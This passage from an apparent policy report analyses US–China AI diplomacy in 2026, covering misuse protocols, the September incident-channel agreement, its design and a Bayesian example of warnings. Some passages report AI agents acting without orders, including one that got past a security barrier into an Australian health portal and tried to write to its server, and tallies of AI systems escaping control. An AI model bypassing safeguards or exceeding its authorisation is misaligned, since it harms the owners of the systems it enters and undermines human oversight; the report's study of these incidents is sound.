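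To address the worry about theft, Singer says American officials should consult the leading developers before deciding what to share, while remembering that the companies have their own interests. That would reduce the risk of revealing too much in a meeting. It would not stop hackers, but they can steal from American companies whether or not the two governments are talking.

Other critics thought the plan was too limited. Chris McGuire, who worked in the Biden administration, wants safety agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development and modestly constrain American capabilities. Triolo has proposed a crisis mechanism with red lines for cyber operations, biosecurity, model theft and the use of AI by third parties. The Brookings paper argues that both proposals ask too much of governments that trust each other so little, and suggests starting with regular meetings of technical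 experts. This is more realistic but falls short of what Bessent announced. Comparing tests will not keep criminals from getting models unless governments turn the experts' conclusions into domestic rules.

A protocol on non-state actors also leaves out some of the most capable attackers. Customer checks in Beijing would not have stopped the state-sponsored group that Anthropic blamed for the 2025 spying campaign. Despite this serious limit, criminals still deserve attention because they are more numerous, and neither government has much interest in protecting those who attack its own banks. But officials should not present a misuse protocol as protection against attacks by the other government.

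Chinese experts had reservations about who would write the practices. The analysts at Fudan University took Bessent's promise to spread American values as confirmation that Washington wanted to set the norms for everyone. The two governments could address this concern by drawing on both countries' documents when drafting the practices. In September 2025, Chinese standards bodies published the second version of an AI safety framework that covers misuse in hacking and in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and grades the risks. The Asia Society considers it a natural reference for technical talks with the United States.

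### Who would carry the practices out

Even willing governments would have trouble putting these practices into effect. The Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both capitals, meaning that the people who know how to test frontier models are not the officials who can order action on the results.

| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Test models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); the NNSA for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Lab and other research institutes |
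| Judge threats to national security | NSA and other intelligence and cyber agencies | Ministries of State Security and Public Security |
| Control release | No agency with a clear mandate | Cyberspace Administration, through registration of AI services |
| Negotiate | Treasury, with the State Department | Foreign Ministry |

CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, knows more about testing frontier models than any other American agency. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate their models, but the agreements are voluntary and it can only make recommendations. It is also politically weak. In April the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication of its evaluations.

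The NSA has far more influence and knows a great deal about hacking. It also breaks into foreign networks, so Chinese officials would have good reason to be careful about what they told it. Bessent was to lead the American side because the AI talks had grown out of his trade negotiations. But the Treasury has little experience with AI policy, and his staff is small.

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that began to combine testing with authority. It set up a secret benchmark for hacking ability, which national security agencies would run with CAISI. Developers of a "covered frontier model" could voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The order focuses on hacking, so it covers biological and other misuse less well. Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because the threshold might reveal what American hackers can already do, but it also prevents American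 officials from showing their Chinese counterparts the standard they use.

The order against Anthropic ten days later showed what can happen without a settled procedure. The Commerce Department feared that adversaries would get around Fable 5's safeguards, so it used export law to bar foreigners from the model. Anthropic then withdrew the model for everyone. Washington evidently had the power to take a model off the market, but it used a law written for exports and partly reversed the decision within weeks.

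China controls the release of AI services more tightly. Developers of large models must complete a security assessment, and registration with the Cyberspace Administration is the main clearance for generative AI. But the agency focuses on information, data and algorithms, and no Chinese body both specialises in the risks of frontier models and has authority over the other ministries. The Foreign Ministry can negotiate about AI but cannot direct the police, the security services or the economic planners.

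The obvious Chinese partner for CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, whose members include the Shanghai AI Lab. The association is a network of institutes, not a government agency, and does not test models itself. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist, which would make its presence at the talks awkward. It would help if Beijing chose one or two institutes and gave them official backing, and the Asia Society thinks the dialogue could push it to do so.

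The organisation says that mistrust and competition remain fundamental. It claims only that poor organisation can defeat an agreement even when both leaders want it, and the summer of 2026 offers some support. Bessent's eight weeks ended in mid-July without any talks. On 21 July Reuters reported that the two governments now planned to hold them in September, before Xi's visit to Washington, and one of its sources said China needed the coming month to decide which ministries to send, according to Quartz. Political caution could also have caused the delay, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

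Choosing delegates was difficult because senior officials seldom had the relevant expertise. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, was rumoured to be a possible delegate. He oversees the Cyberspace Administration and could take a warning directly to Xi, but he is not an AI specialist. Reuters' sources said Beijing wanted technical talks rather than political ones, which would be a change from the 2024 talks in Geneva. Triolo expected the first session to produce agreement on a few basic terms at most, such as what counts as a frontier model.

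## The Washington summit and the design of an AI incident channel, September 2026

The AI talks that Bessent had promised for the summer took place in New York on 20 September 2026, four days before Trump received Xi at the White House. By the end of that week the two governments had agreed to keep talking and to create an incident channel. Each government announced this in three sentences, without explaining how the channel would work.

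### What the experts proposed

Earlier that month, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University had published proposals on military AI. Both take part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, whose full name, according to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, is the U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and National Security. They did not write a joint plan. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presents one American and one Chinese view. The Reuters report that AsiaOne carried describes three main ideas:

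- AI should never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. Jiang wants both governments to accept this as an explicit red line.
- Only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack with grave consequences. Sisson applies this to nuclear command and strategically important infrastructure, and Jiang wants protection for energy, finance and healthcare.
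- The two militaries should have a hotline for AI incidents. One government could use it to tell the other that an unusual operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

The first two proposals restrict AI systems that act alone. An autonomous agent would be barred from attacking nuclear command, but a human officer could apparently still order such an attack. This makes the proposals easier to accept, since neither military would have to give up a target. It also makes them hard to check, because compliance depends on whether a person or a model gave the commands.

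Jiang also wants the two countries to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", since they could otherwise use the term for different amounts of autonomy. For example, one military might think it enough for an officer to approve a list of targets in the morning and let AI agents attack them all day, while the other might require an officer to approve each attack.

Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that month that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle", which does not suggest that his government is eager to restrict it. The hotline was the least demanding idea, and Ruhl (2024) had already proposed one in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, three weeks after the Geneva talks.

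### Eight hours in New York

*US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described the coming talks as the first official ones devoted exclusively to AI since Trump's return to office. They turned out to be part of a larger trade negotiation. Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng at the offices of JPMorgan Chase. The meeting lasted eight hours, according to *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary published on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

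China's Commerce Ministry counted the New York meeting as the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations, then in their eighth round, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This explains why, a few days later, both governments wrote about the "next" exchange.

According to Lonergan, the American officials proposed a dialogue that would also be used to notify the other side of AI-related national security incidents. Bessent compared it to other cross-border activity and said the aim was "moving from opaque to more transparency". By the end of the summit, the dialogue and the incident channel had become separate items. Separating them is an improvement because an emergency line has to work between meetings and should keep working if one government cancels a meeting.

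Huxiu reports that Greer kept chip export controls off the agenda. On 8 September, three American agencies had accused six Chinese AI companies of distilling American models, but the Chinese delegation still came. Chinese officials had used the 2024 talks to complain about American restrictions, so their willingness to discuss AI on these terms was a change. The AI talks are part of the trade negotiations, so they may end if the trade truce collapses, and Trump and Xi extended that truce by only two months.

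Chinese commentators linked the incident channel to an episode in which US forces nearly boarded a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. In the spring, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to assess the ship, and it produced a false report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN revealed this two days before the New York talks, and Huxiu treats the timing as significant. The Pentagon declined to comment.

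Reuters had reported the plans for the talks two weeks before CNN's story, so the story cannot have prompted them. It may have strengthened the case for a channel, though neither government has linked the story to the channel. CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a programme from China's state broadcaster, also told the story in its coverage of the summit.

### Two accounts of the summit

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. At the White House on the 24th, he called both countries leading nations in AI and said they had a responsibility to keep its development "always under human control", according to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026).

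The summit produced no joint statement on AI. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, wrote on 25 September that it had ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House issued the American account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late that night. Xinhua published the Chinese list of results, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), on 26 September. Beijing also published a longer account of the two leaders' discussions.

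| | White House sentences on AI | Chinese texts |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" |
| Subject | "Risks and benefits" | "Risks and benefits" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |
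| Human control | Not mentioned | In Xi's speech and the account of the discussion, but not in the list of results |
| Misuse | Not mentioned | In the account of the discussion, but not in the list of results |
| Best-practice protocol | Not mentioned | Not in the list of results |

The two governments agreed on more than the different names suggest. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both sides' sentences on the dialogue and the channel, which match almost word for word, so officials had probably negotiated them. Only the Chinese side included the phrases about human control and misuse. Beijing wrote that the two countries "can" continue their dialogue and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", and "can" reads more like Xi's suggestion than a promise by both leaders.

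In May, Bessent announced a protocol against misuse, while Beijing confirmed only talks. In September, Beijing mentioned misuse, but Washington left it out of its statements on AI. Neither government mentioned the protocol in its announcements. Officials may still be working on it within the dialogue, but the summit produced no public sign of that.

The White House said the leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Chinese list, published hours later, uses "AI" throughout. On 29 September Trump ordered the US government to adopt the new name and stop recognising the old one. The change is a problem because experts already use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than people, so an official could argue that no "SI incident" has ever happened. Any agreement on the channel will need to define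 the term.

Trump did not seem to want much more, saying in September that he wanted to leave the subject where it was. Some American supporters of the talks share that caution. *AI Dialogue with China*, written after the May summit by the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, supports crisis channels but warns that talks can drift towards enforceable limits on AI. It cites the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention as agreements that began as talks.

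Beijing did not present the channel as a change of policy. At a press briefing on 28 September, a journalist suggested that the arrangement reflected the American preference for narrow warnings over China's broader plans for governing AI. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that China was willing to keep in touch with Washington through the AI Dialogue, but that the UN should remain the main forum, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).

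Accounts differ on whether the channel already exists. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV News that as far as he knew it had begun to operate. Rudd is well connected in both capitals, and officials may have exchanged contact details privately. But the governments had agreed only to establish a channel, and in late September Huxiu described it as still a concept. Since neither government has announced that the channel is open, the safer reading is that it has been agreed but is not yet working.

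#### The military memorandum

The Chinese list adds, below its eight numbered points, that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on "crisis communication and prevention" as soon as possible. According to the Associated Press report carried by ABC News, both governments decided to speed up this work. Neither government published a draft or deadline, and the Chinese sentence on the memorandum does not mention AI.

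The named parties are the militaries, so Beijing could probably suspend the memorandum as easily as it suspended meetings under the 1998 maritime agreement. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was more hopeful. He saw the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

The memorandum and the incident channel could overlap. If an AI agent run by the American military entered a Chinese power company's network by mistake, the Pentagon would know most about it, but the incident would also fall under the incident channel. The two governments would have to decide which line to use first. Otherwise Beijing might receive two different explanations, or each American office might assume that the other had called.

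### What the governments have to decide

A working channel needs rules on what counts as an incident, who sends and receives messages, what the messages contain, how the receiver knows they are genuine, how soon a reply is due and what each side may keep secret. As of early December, neither government had publicly settled any of these.

#### Which incidents count

No human had ordered the agents to break into Hugging Face. Another OpenAI agent also acted without orders in Australia in June. According to CCTV News, it was collecting medical data when a security barrier stopped it. It got around the barrier, entered a portal of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. In the cargo ship case, however, officers launched the operation because they believed a chatbot's mistake, and no AI system escaped or hacked anything.

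A definition based on cause, such as "an AI system acted without authorisation", would include Hugging Face and Australia but exclude the ship. A definition based on likely consequence, such as "an AI error could make the other government think it is under attack", would include the ship but might exclude Australia, where the damage seems to have been small. The second definition suits an emergency line better because the line is meant to prevent retaliation. Officials could discuss less urgent cases at regular meetings.

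The threshold also affects how many messages arrive. Huxiu cites a British organisation, CLTR, that had recorded 1,664 cases of AI systems escaping control by August 2026, 306 of them in July. If each July case had led to a message, staff would have received about ten a day and might have stopped reading them carefully.

The New York proposal concerned national security incidents, but Huxiu asks who would decide that a threat was serious enough, and whether one government could set the threshold alone. China wants equal terms. One solution would be to let either side use the line whenever it is worried, but require a message only in a short list of cases, such as an AI agent entering the other country's nuclear command, power grid or main payment system. The governments would then have to agree only on that list.

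#### Who answers

Bessent has led the American side, but the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share responsibility for AI and national security. In China, the Foreign Ministry's arms control department formally covers AI, along with nuclear weapons and missiles, but He Lifeng's trade team held the first talks. Trade negotiators can agree to create a line, but they are poorly suited to answering it in an emergency at any hour.

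Jiang wants a military hotline, while Logogram recommended civilian agencies. Military officers are more likely to know whether their side is running an operation, and they can stop it. Civilians may be more willing to answer during a political quarrel. A civilian desk staffed around the clock could combine some of these advantages if it had a direct link to the military and to the country's main AI companies. Its staff would need permission to acknowledge a message without asking their superiors.

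Godek and Elmgren would go beyond a communication line and create a standing US–China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue, modelled partly on the 1998 maritime agreement. This would help because the people sending and receiving warnings would already know each other. The AI Dialogue could build that familiarity if the same officials attended each time.

#### What a message contains

A first message should consist mostly of facts that the other side can check. It could state when the incident began, which machines are involved, which systems they have reached, what the sender is doing to stop them and when the next message will come. The sender could then use one of Jiang's descriptions and call the incident accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

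The last option is useful because officials will often know very little at first. If they have to give a cause immediately, they may guess wrong, and their correction will look like a lie. Facts are also better than assurances about motive because the other side can check them. A Chinese engineer can check whether an attack came from the listed addresses, but can't check an American official's motives. ChinaTalk points out that under the 2015 cyber agreement, neither side trusted the other to judge "intent".

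#### How the receiver knows it is genuine

A forged warning could do more harm than no warning. A criminal imitating an American official might persuade Beijing to ignore a real attack, or might claim American responsibility for an attack that Washington knew nothing about. AI can now imitate voices, so a familiar voice on the phone proves little. It would be safer to send text over dedicated, encrypted equipment, using codes that the two sides had exchanged in person. An embassy could also confirm the most serious messages. Regular test messages would show that the equipment worked and that someone was reading them.

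The designers of a line could not be sure of avoiding the cryptographic weaknesses announced on 5 December, because the affected algorithms are still secret. Newer post-quantum methods or hand-delivered secret keys would be a sensible precaution. Each government would also want to inspect the equipment, since its crisis staff would be using a machine that its main rival had helped to choose.

Authentication only proves who sent a message. It does not make the message true.

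#### How fast, and how much stays secret

A model can now take over a hardened network in little more than five hours, so the 48 hours or more that the Defense Telephone Link allows for a response would be far too long for an AI incident. The receiving desk should acknowledge a message within minutes and send a first answer within an hour or two, even if only to say that officials are checking.

A fast line between governments is of little use if the company responsible is slow to tell its own government. OpenAI did not notice the Australian intrusion until a review in August, and it emailed the Australian government on 10 September, nearly three months after the intrusion. CCTV News gave this delay considerable attention. Washington and Beijing would each need a domestic rule requiring companies to report such accidents within hours.

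Both sides would keep some things secret, including how they detected the intrusion, the unknown flaws the AI system had used and any intelligence operations on the same network. They could still offer evidence. For example, Washington could tell Beijing that it would disconnect certain machines at 14:00, and Chinese defenders could watch whether the attack stopped. A government that had ordered the attack could do this too, but only by giving up the attack or moving it elsewhere. The method would fail if the agents had copied themselves to other machines, because the attack would continue and an honest warning would look false. The sender should therefore promise only what it can control, such as disconnecting the machines.

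### How much a warning is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how far a warning might help.

Suppose Chinese defenders discover an intrusion from American machines. They think there is a 30% chance that Washington ordered it and a 70% chance that it was an accident. They expect Washington to send a warning in 80% of accidents. In the other 20%, nobody notices in time or dares to call. They also expect Washington to send a false warning, as cover, in 30% of deliberate attacks.

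Out of 1,000 such intrusions, the results would be:

| | Accidents | Deliberate attacks | Chance that the intrusion was deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any message | 700 | 300 | 30% |
| A warning arrives | 560 | 90 | 90 ÷ 650, about 14% |
| No warning arrives | 140 | 210 | 210 ÷ 350, or 60% |

The warning cuts the suspicion by more than half, even though the defenders know that Washington sometimes lies. This is an application of Bayes' rule, which updates an estimate by comparing how likely the evidence is under each explanation. Here the chance after a warning is

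(0.3 × 0.3) ÷ (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.14.

Now suppose that the two sides share evidence, such as machine addresses and the time of a shutdown, and that this makes lying harder and cuts the share of deliberate attacks with a false warning from 30% to 5%. Then 15 of the 300 deliberate attacks come with a false warning, while the number of honest warnings stays at 560. The chance that an intrusion with a warning was deliberate falls to 15 ÷ 575, or about 3%.

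In the same example, having a channel would make the 140 accidents that Washington failed to report look worse than they would without one. The estimate would stay at 30% if there were no channel. Once a channel exists, silence raises it to 60%, or to about 67% if evidence has made false warnings rare. The Chinese side should therefore ask before drawing conclusions from silence, especially in the first hours.

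Slow reporting by companies makes this problem worse, and faster reporting could improve the channel as much as better diplomacy. If OpenAI's delays were typical and Washington warned Beijing in only 20% of accidents, there would be 140 honest warnings and 90 false ones. A warning would then raise the probability that the incident was a deliberate attack from 30% to about 39%, because Washington would be more likely to call after an attack than after an accident.

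In a crisis, the defenders might already think there was a 70% chance of a deliberate attack. An ordinary warning would lower that estimate only to about 47%, while shared evidence would lower it to about 13%. Evidence would therefore matter most during a confrontation, when both sides would be least willing to share it.

Real officials would not have exact percentages, and the example leaves out criminals and other countries that might have used American machines. But whatever the numbers, a warning reassures the receiver only if the sender is more likely to send it after an accident than after an attack.

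### Deception, spying and delay

A government could use the channel to falsely describe an attack as an accident. It could already do this through an embassy or a press statement, though the channel might make the lie more convincing. But to use the channel this way, the government would have to admit that the intrusion came from its country, which it might otherwise have denied, and give details that the victim could check.

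Frequent lying would also make the channel useless to the liar. If every deliberate attack in the example came with a false warning, a warning would leave the estimate at about 35%, slightly higher than before it arrived. A government that tells the truth for years and lies once, before a major attack, is harder to guard against, and no message format can prevent that. The receiver can limit the harm by continuing to defend its networks whatever the message says, and using the warning only to decide whether to retaliate.

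The objection about spying is stronger. A Chinese official who asks whether an intrusion is American reveals that China has found it. If the intrusion was an intelligence operation, the Americans learn that they need to hide better. A government might also stage a small accident to see how quickly the other side notices and which office replies.

Short, standard messages would reduce this risk because they would not explain how the victim had found the intruder. The receiver could also reply on a fixed schedule so that the timing revealed little. But these measures cannot conceal the discovery itself, so defenders who suspected quiet espionage would probably say nothing and keep watching. The channel is more likely to be useful for conspicuous incidents, such as an agent spreading through hospitals, where the victim would give nothing away by asking. Those are also the incidents most likely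 to provoke a quick response.

The third objection is that an attacker could stall by describing an incident as "still under investigation." While Beijing waited, American hackers could copy more data or disable more systems. To limit this, the two sides could agree that the description expires after a few hours unless the sender supplies new facts, and that the sender should stop any machines it controls in the meantime. Chinese engineers could also disconnect their own systems at once while Beijing delayed any retaliation, and a bank or a port would rarely lose much if its government took another two hours to decide on a response.

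The exception is an intrusion that seems to threaten a country's ability to order a nuclear strike. The country's leaders might think they could not wait two hours, and a message asking them to wait could look like part of the attack. Because a channel would be least useful in this most dangerous case, there is good reason to combine it with Jiang's red line, which would require developers and commanders to keep AI agents out of nuclear command networks before anyone needs to send a warning.

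## Rival security interests and the Shenzhen summit, November to December 2026

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, their third meeting that year. According to the American account, they agreed that AI must not launch a major military operation without a human involved. Three days earlier, Washington had announced tighter limits on the AI chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Both governments want protection from AI's dangers, but neither wants to fall behind the other. This rivalry hinders some parts of a protocol much more than others.

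### Bessent's plan and the November exchange

Bessent described the American plan on 10 November at the New York gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises his text, which the Treasury released that day. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command. He also expected them to set up a direct channel so that either could promptly tell the other about serious incidents involving its models.

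On a literal reading, each government would report accidents with models from its own country. That works for a case like the attack on Hugging Face, in which an American company was running the agents, but it works badly for open-weight models. If a gang in a third country used a downloaded DeepSeek model against an American bank, Beijing would be the one to report the incident, even though it would know less about it than the bank did.

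Bessent also warned that "we should harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. As in May, he spoke of best practices, but neither report of the speech mentions a protocol or non-state actors. In June he had said that America's biggest risk on AI was China getting ahead, Seth reported in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026).

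The Chinese account of the speech was less detailed. In *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, Shi and Liu (2026) wrote for Xinhua that the two countries were "currently establishing" the dialogue. They did not mention the testing exchange or the channel, but this may mean little, since they covered several speakers and gave Bessent only a few lines.

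The two governments had announced their next exchange for November. A news search on 6 December 2026 found no report that it had taken place, and therefore no delegate names or results, but one search cannot rule out a quiet meeting. The governments might also count another meeting, such as the Shenzhen summit, as the exchange. Beijing had treated the trade talks in New York as the first AI dialogue, and Bessent had said that the summit would advance the AI talks. But *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the presidents met for only about an hour. They also had tariffs, farm exports and Iran to discuss, which left too little time to compare testing methods in any detail.

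### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

The two presidents were in Shenzhen for the annual summit of APEC, a group of Pacific economies. Trump said there that the United States opposed global rules that might constrain AI. Xi asked the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) describes these as contrasting approaches.

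Trump's and Xi's positions are less opposed than they sound. Trump was rejecting global rules, while Xi was asking for coordination between the two governments, which Trump had already accepted in September. They could agree on a bilateral arrangement and still disagree about a global one, at least until Beijing tried to take the arrangement to the UN.

It is less clear whether the two leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) takes the phrase from an NBC interview in which Trump added that "we didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance is an aggregator, so the exact wording is uncertain.

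There is somewhat better evidence from the next day, 20 November, when Trump held a news conference at the White House. He had not formally taken questions in China, as Ordoñez noted in *Trump holds press conference after meeting with Xi and Putin* (2026). According to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, he told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to develop joint guardrails. This went only slightly further than his remark on the flight home from Beijing in May, when he spoke of "possibly working together for guardrails", because the agreement he described was still only to develop them.

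#### Humans and military decisions

Bessent was more specific on CNBC that day, saying the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

A rule covering any military decision is different from one covering only major actions. The US Navy's Phalanx gun can automatically detect and shoot at an incoming missile, because a sailor might be too slow. That would break the first rule but probably not the second. The narrower rule is more believable, since neither navy is likely to give up such defences, but it would still need a definition of "major".

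Either version covers more than the agreement Biden and Xi reached in Lima, which applied only to the decision to use nuclear weapons. But both are weaker because Lima called for human *control*, whereas a human can be *involved* in an operation just by approving it once at the start. The narrower rule would also not restrict most hacking. Breaking into a power company's network and waiting there would hardly count as a major military operation, and the people who ran the 2025 spying campaign with Claude approved every important step, so it would have met a requirement for human involvement.

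Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, wrote on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The public account comes from Washington, though it is consistent with Xi's call for human control. The understanding is best read as a statement of principle that requires very little of either military, which probably helps explain why an hour was enough to reach it.

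Russian President Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, and Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) reports that the three reached agreements on energy and nuclear risks. Russia matters to US–China protocols because an American or Chinese officer who found an AI agent in a nuclear network would have to consider Moscow as a possible source.

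### Chip controls

The Commerce Department announced its new restrictions on 16 November, and they took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. Chinese companies had been renting time on advanced Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, which let them use the chips without importing them. The rule requires a licence for the advanced chips in a data centre that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

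The rented chips seem to matter a great deal. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to them. Chinese companies can still apply to buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier AI chip, but Bessent said they had ordered few because China was trying to build its own chips.

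The controls give Beijing more reason to suspect that American proposals for open-weight rules are meant to hold back Chinese companies, since the US government has just tried to slow those companies by other means. A company short of chips also has a reason to use them for training and skimp on safety tests.

Washington may lose information too. A data centre operator can see which company is renting its chips, how many it uses and for how long. Once Chinese developers move to Chinese chips at home, foreign operators will no longer see this, and any checks on who is using the computing power will be up to the Chinese authorities.

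On 3 December, Congress was weighing stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). Putting the controls in law would affect diplomacy as well as trade, because Trump's administration can relax a Commerce Department rule during a negotiation but would need Congress to repeal a law. Trump's party had also just lost ground in the midterm elections. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think the chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and the changing politics in Washington will all test the improvement in relations.

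### Accusations of model copying

The American complaint about distillation is more awkward for the talks than an ordinary trade dispute, because it concerns the same models, customers and records that a protocol against misuse would cover. A developer distils a rival's model by training its own on the rival model's answers, which doesn't require stealing the weights. American developers forbid this in their terms of service, but a copier can spread its questions over thousands of accounts or buy access through resellers.

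Washington also has a safety argument. A copied model may gain some of the original's ability to find software flaws but not its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and its developer may then publish the weights. In the CNBC interview, Bessent said it was important for American companies to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were already using.

The dispute makes customer checks harder to agree on. A check strict enough to stop distillation would have to keep out Chinese AI companies, including those that only want to test their own defences, while a check aimed at terrorists could let these companies in. Beijing has good reason to accept the second kind and reject the first, so the protocol would have to state which kind it required.

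Sharing methods for monitoring misuse raises a similar problem. Developers find both distillers and hackers partly by looking for odd patterns in their request logs. If American companies told Chinese ones how they detect a gang that uses many accounts, they would also be telling them how to distil a model without getting caught.

The accusations are less of an obstacle to exchanging testing methods. A few dozen test results would be of little use for copying a model, and the two sides could compare how they organise tests without exchanging any answers. The accusations hardly affect the incident channel.

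### Spies and the people who would do the talking

Before the summit, The New York Times reported a past relationship between Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, and a businesswoman whom American security services suspected was a Chinese intelligence asset. China's Foreign Ministry called the spying accusations groundless and "a smear". Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that the relationship had compromised national security or company secrets. Huang had resigned by the time Trump and Xi met.

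Nobody has publicly shown that any secret changed hands, and Bessent said the presidents did not discuss the case, so it did not stop the summit. It is likely to have a larger effect on people at lower levels. Technical talks need engineers who know how frontier models behave, and most of them work for companies. After a scandal like this, American engineers may not want to explain to security investigators why they have been having dinner with Chinese officials, and Chinese engineers have at least as much to fear.

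Each government also suspects the other, with some reason, of using the talks to gather intelligence. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported in July that former officials recommended the talks partly because they would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Those officials were trying to persuade sceptical Americans, but their argument could also give Chinese security officials a reason to send diplomats with no sensitive knowledge. If both governments did this, their delegations would be unable to compare safety tests.

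The practical answer is to decide in advance what the experts may discuss and let each government clear its own people to discuss it. This would make the meetings duller, but it would protect the participants, who could show that they had stayed within their instructions.

### Taiwan and offensive cyber tools

Taiwan is the issue most likely to interrupt the talks, since China has suspended military contacts over it before. It also makes an agreement hard to word, even with goodwill on both sides. If the two governments promised not to let AI agents attack "the other country's" power grid, they would have to settle whether that covered Taiwan's. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and would not sign a text that protected it as someone else's territory. Washington would not want to sign one that implied the island's grid was China's own affair. They would probably leave Taiwan out, so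 the promise would not cover the place where a war between them is most likely to start.

The incident channel has the same gap. If a Chinese company's AI agents accidentally shut down hospitals in Taipei, a quick explanation to Washington might prevent a crisis. But by sending one, Beijing would accept that the United States had a right to be told about events in Taiwan. The governments could avoid this by agreeing that a message concedes nothing about sovereignty. Diplomats often put such a clause into agreements on disputed territory, and this one would have to be in place before an incident.

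Both militaries also want to keep their offensive cyber tools, largely because of a possible war over Taiwan. Chinese hackers could delay American reinforcements by disrupting ports and communications on Guam. American hackers could try to blind the sensors that China would use to find American ships. Both militaries may see hacking as a way to gain an advantage without killing many people, so commanders are unlikely to give it up while planning for such a war.

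Even a short list of forbidden targets has a drawback for both governments. If they agreed to spare hospitals and nuclear command, each might conclude that the other considered ports and railways acceptable targets. Negotiators could add a sentence denying this, as they often do, but planners on both sides could still infer it from the list.

The obstacles affect the three parts of a protocol to different degrees:

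| Obstacle | Practices against misuse | Restraint in cyberspace | Incident channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Serious, above all for open-weight rules | Slight | Slight, unless Beijing suspends all AI talks in protest |
| Model copying | Serious for customer checks and monitoring | Slight | Slight |
| Espionage | Limits who attends and what they share | Serious, since spies need the same access | Moderate, since a question can reveal a discovery |
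| Taiwan | Slight | Serious | Serious, since Beijing may stop answering |
| Offensive cyber tools | Slight for criminals, serious for state hackers | Serious | Moderate, since a warning may expose an operation |

Commercial rivalry is the main obstacle to practices against AI misuse, while military rivalry is the main obstacle to restraint in cyberattacks. The crisis communication channel faces the fewest permanent obstacles, but the main one would arise during a crisis over Taiwan, when the two governments would need it most.

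### Why cheating is hard to detect

Inspectors can count missiles because missiles are large, few and hard to move. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a pack of cards. Its owner can rename or encrypt it to look like any other data.

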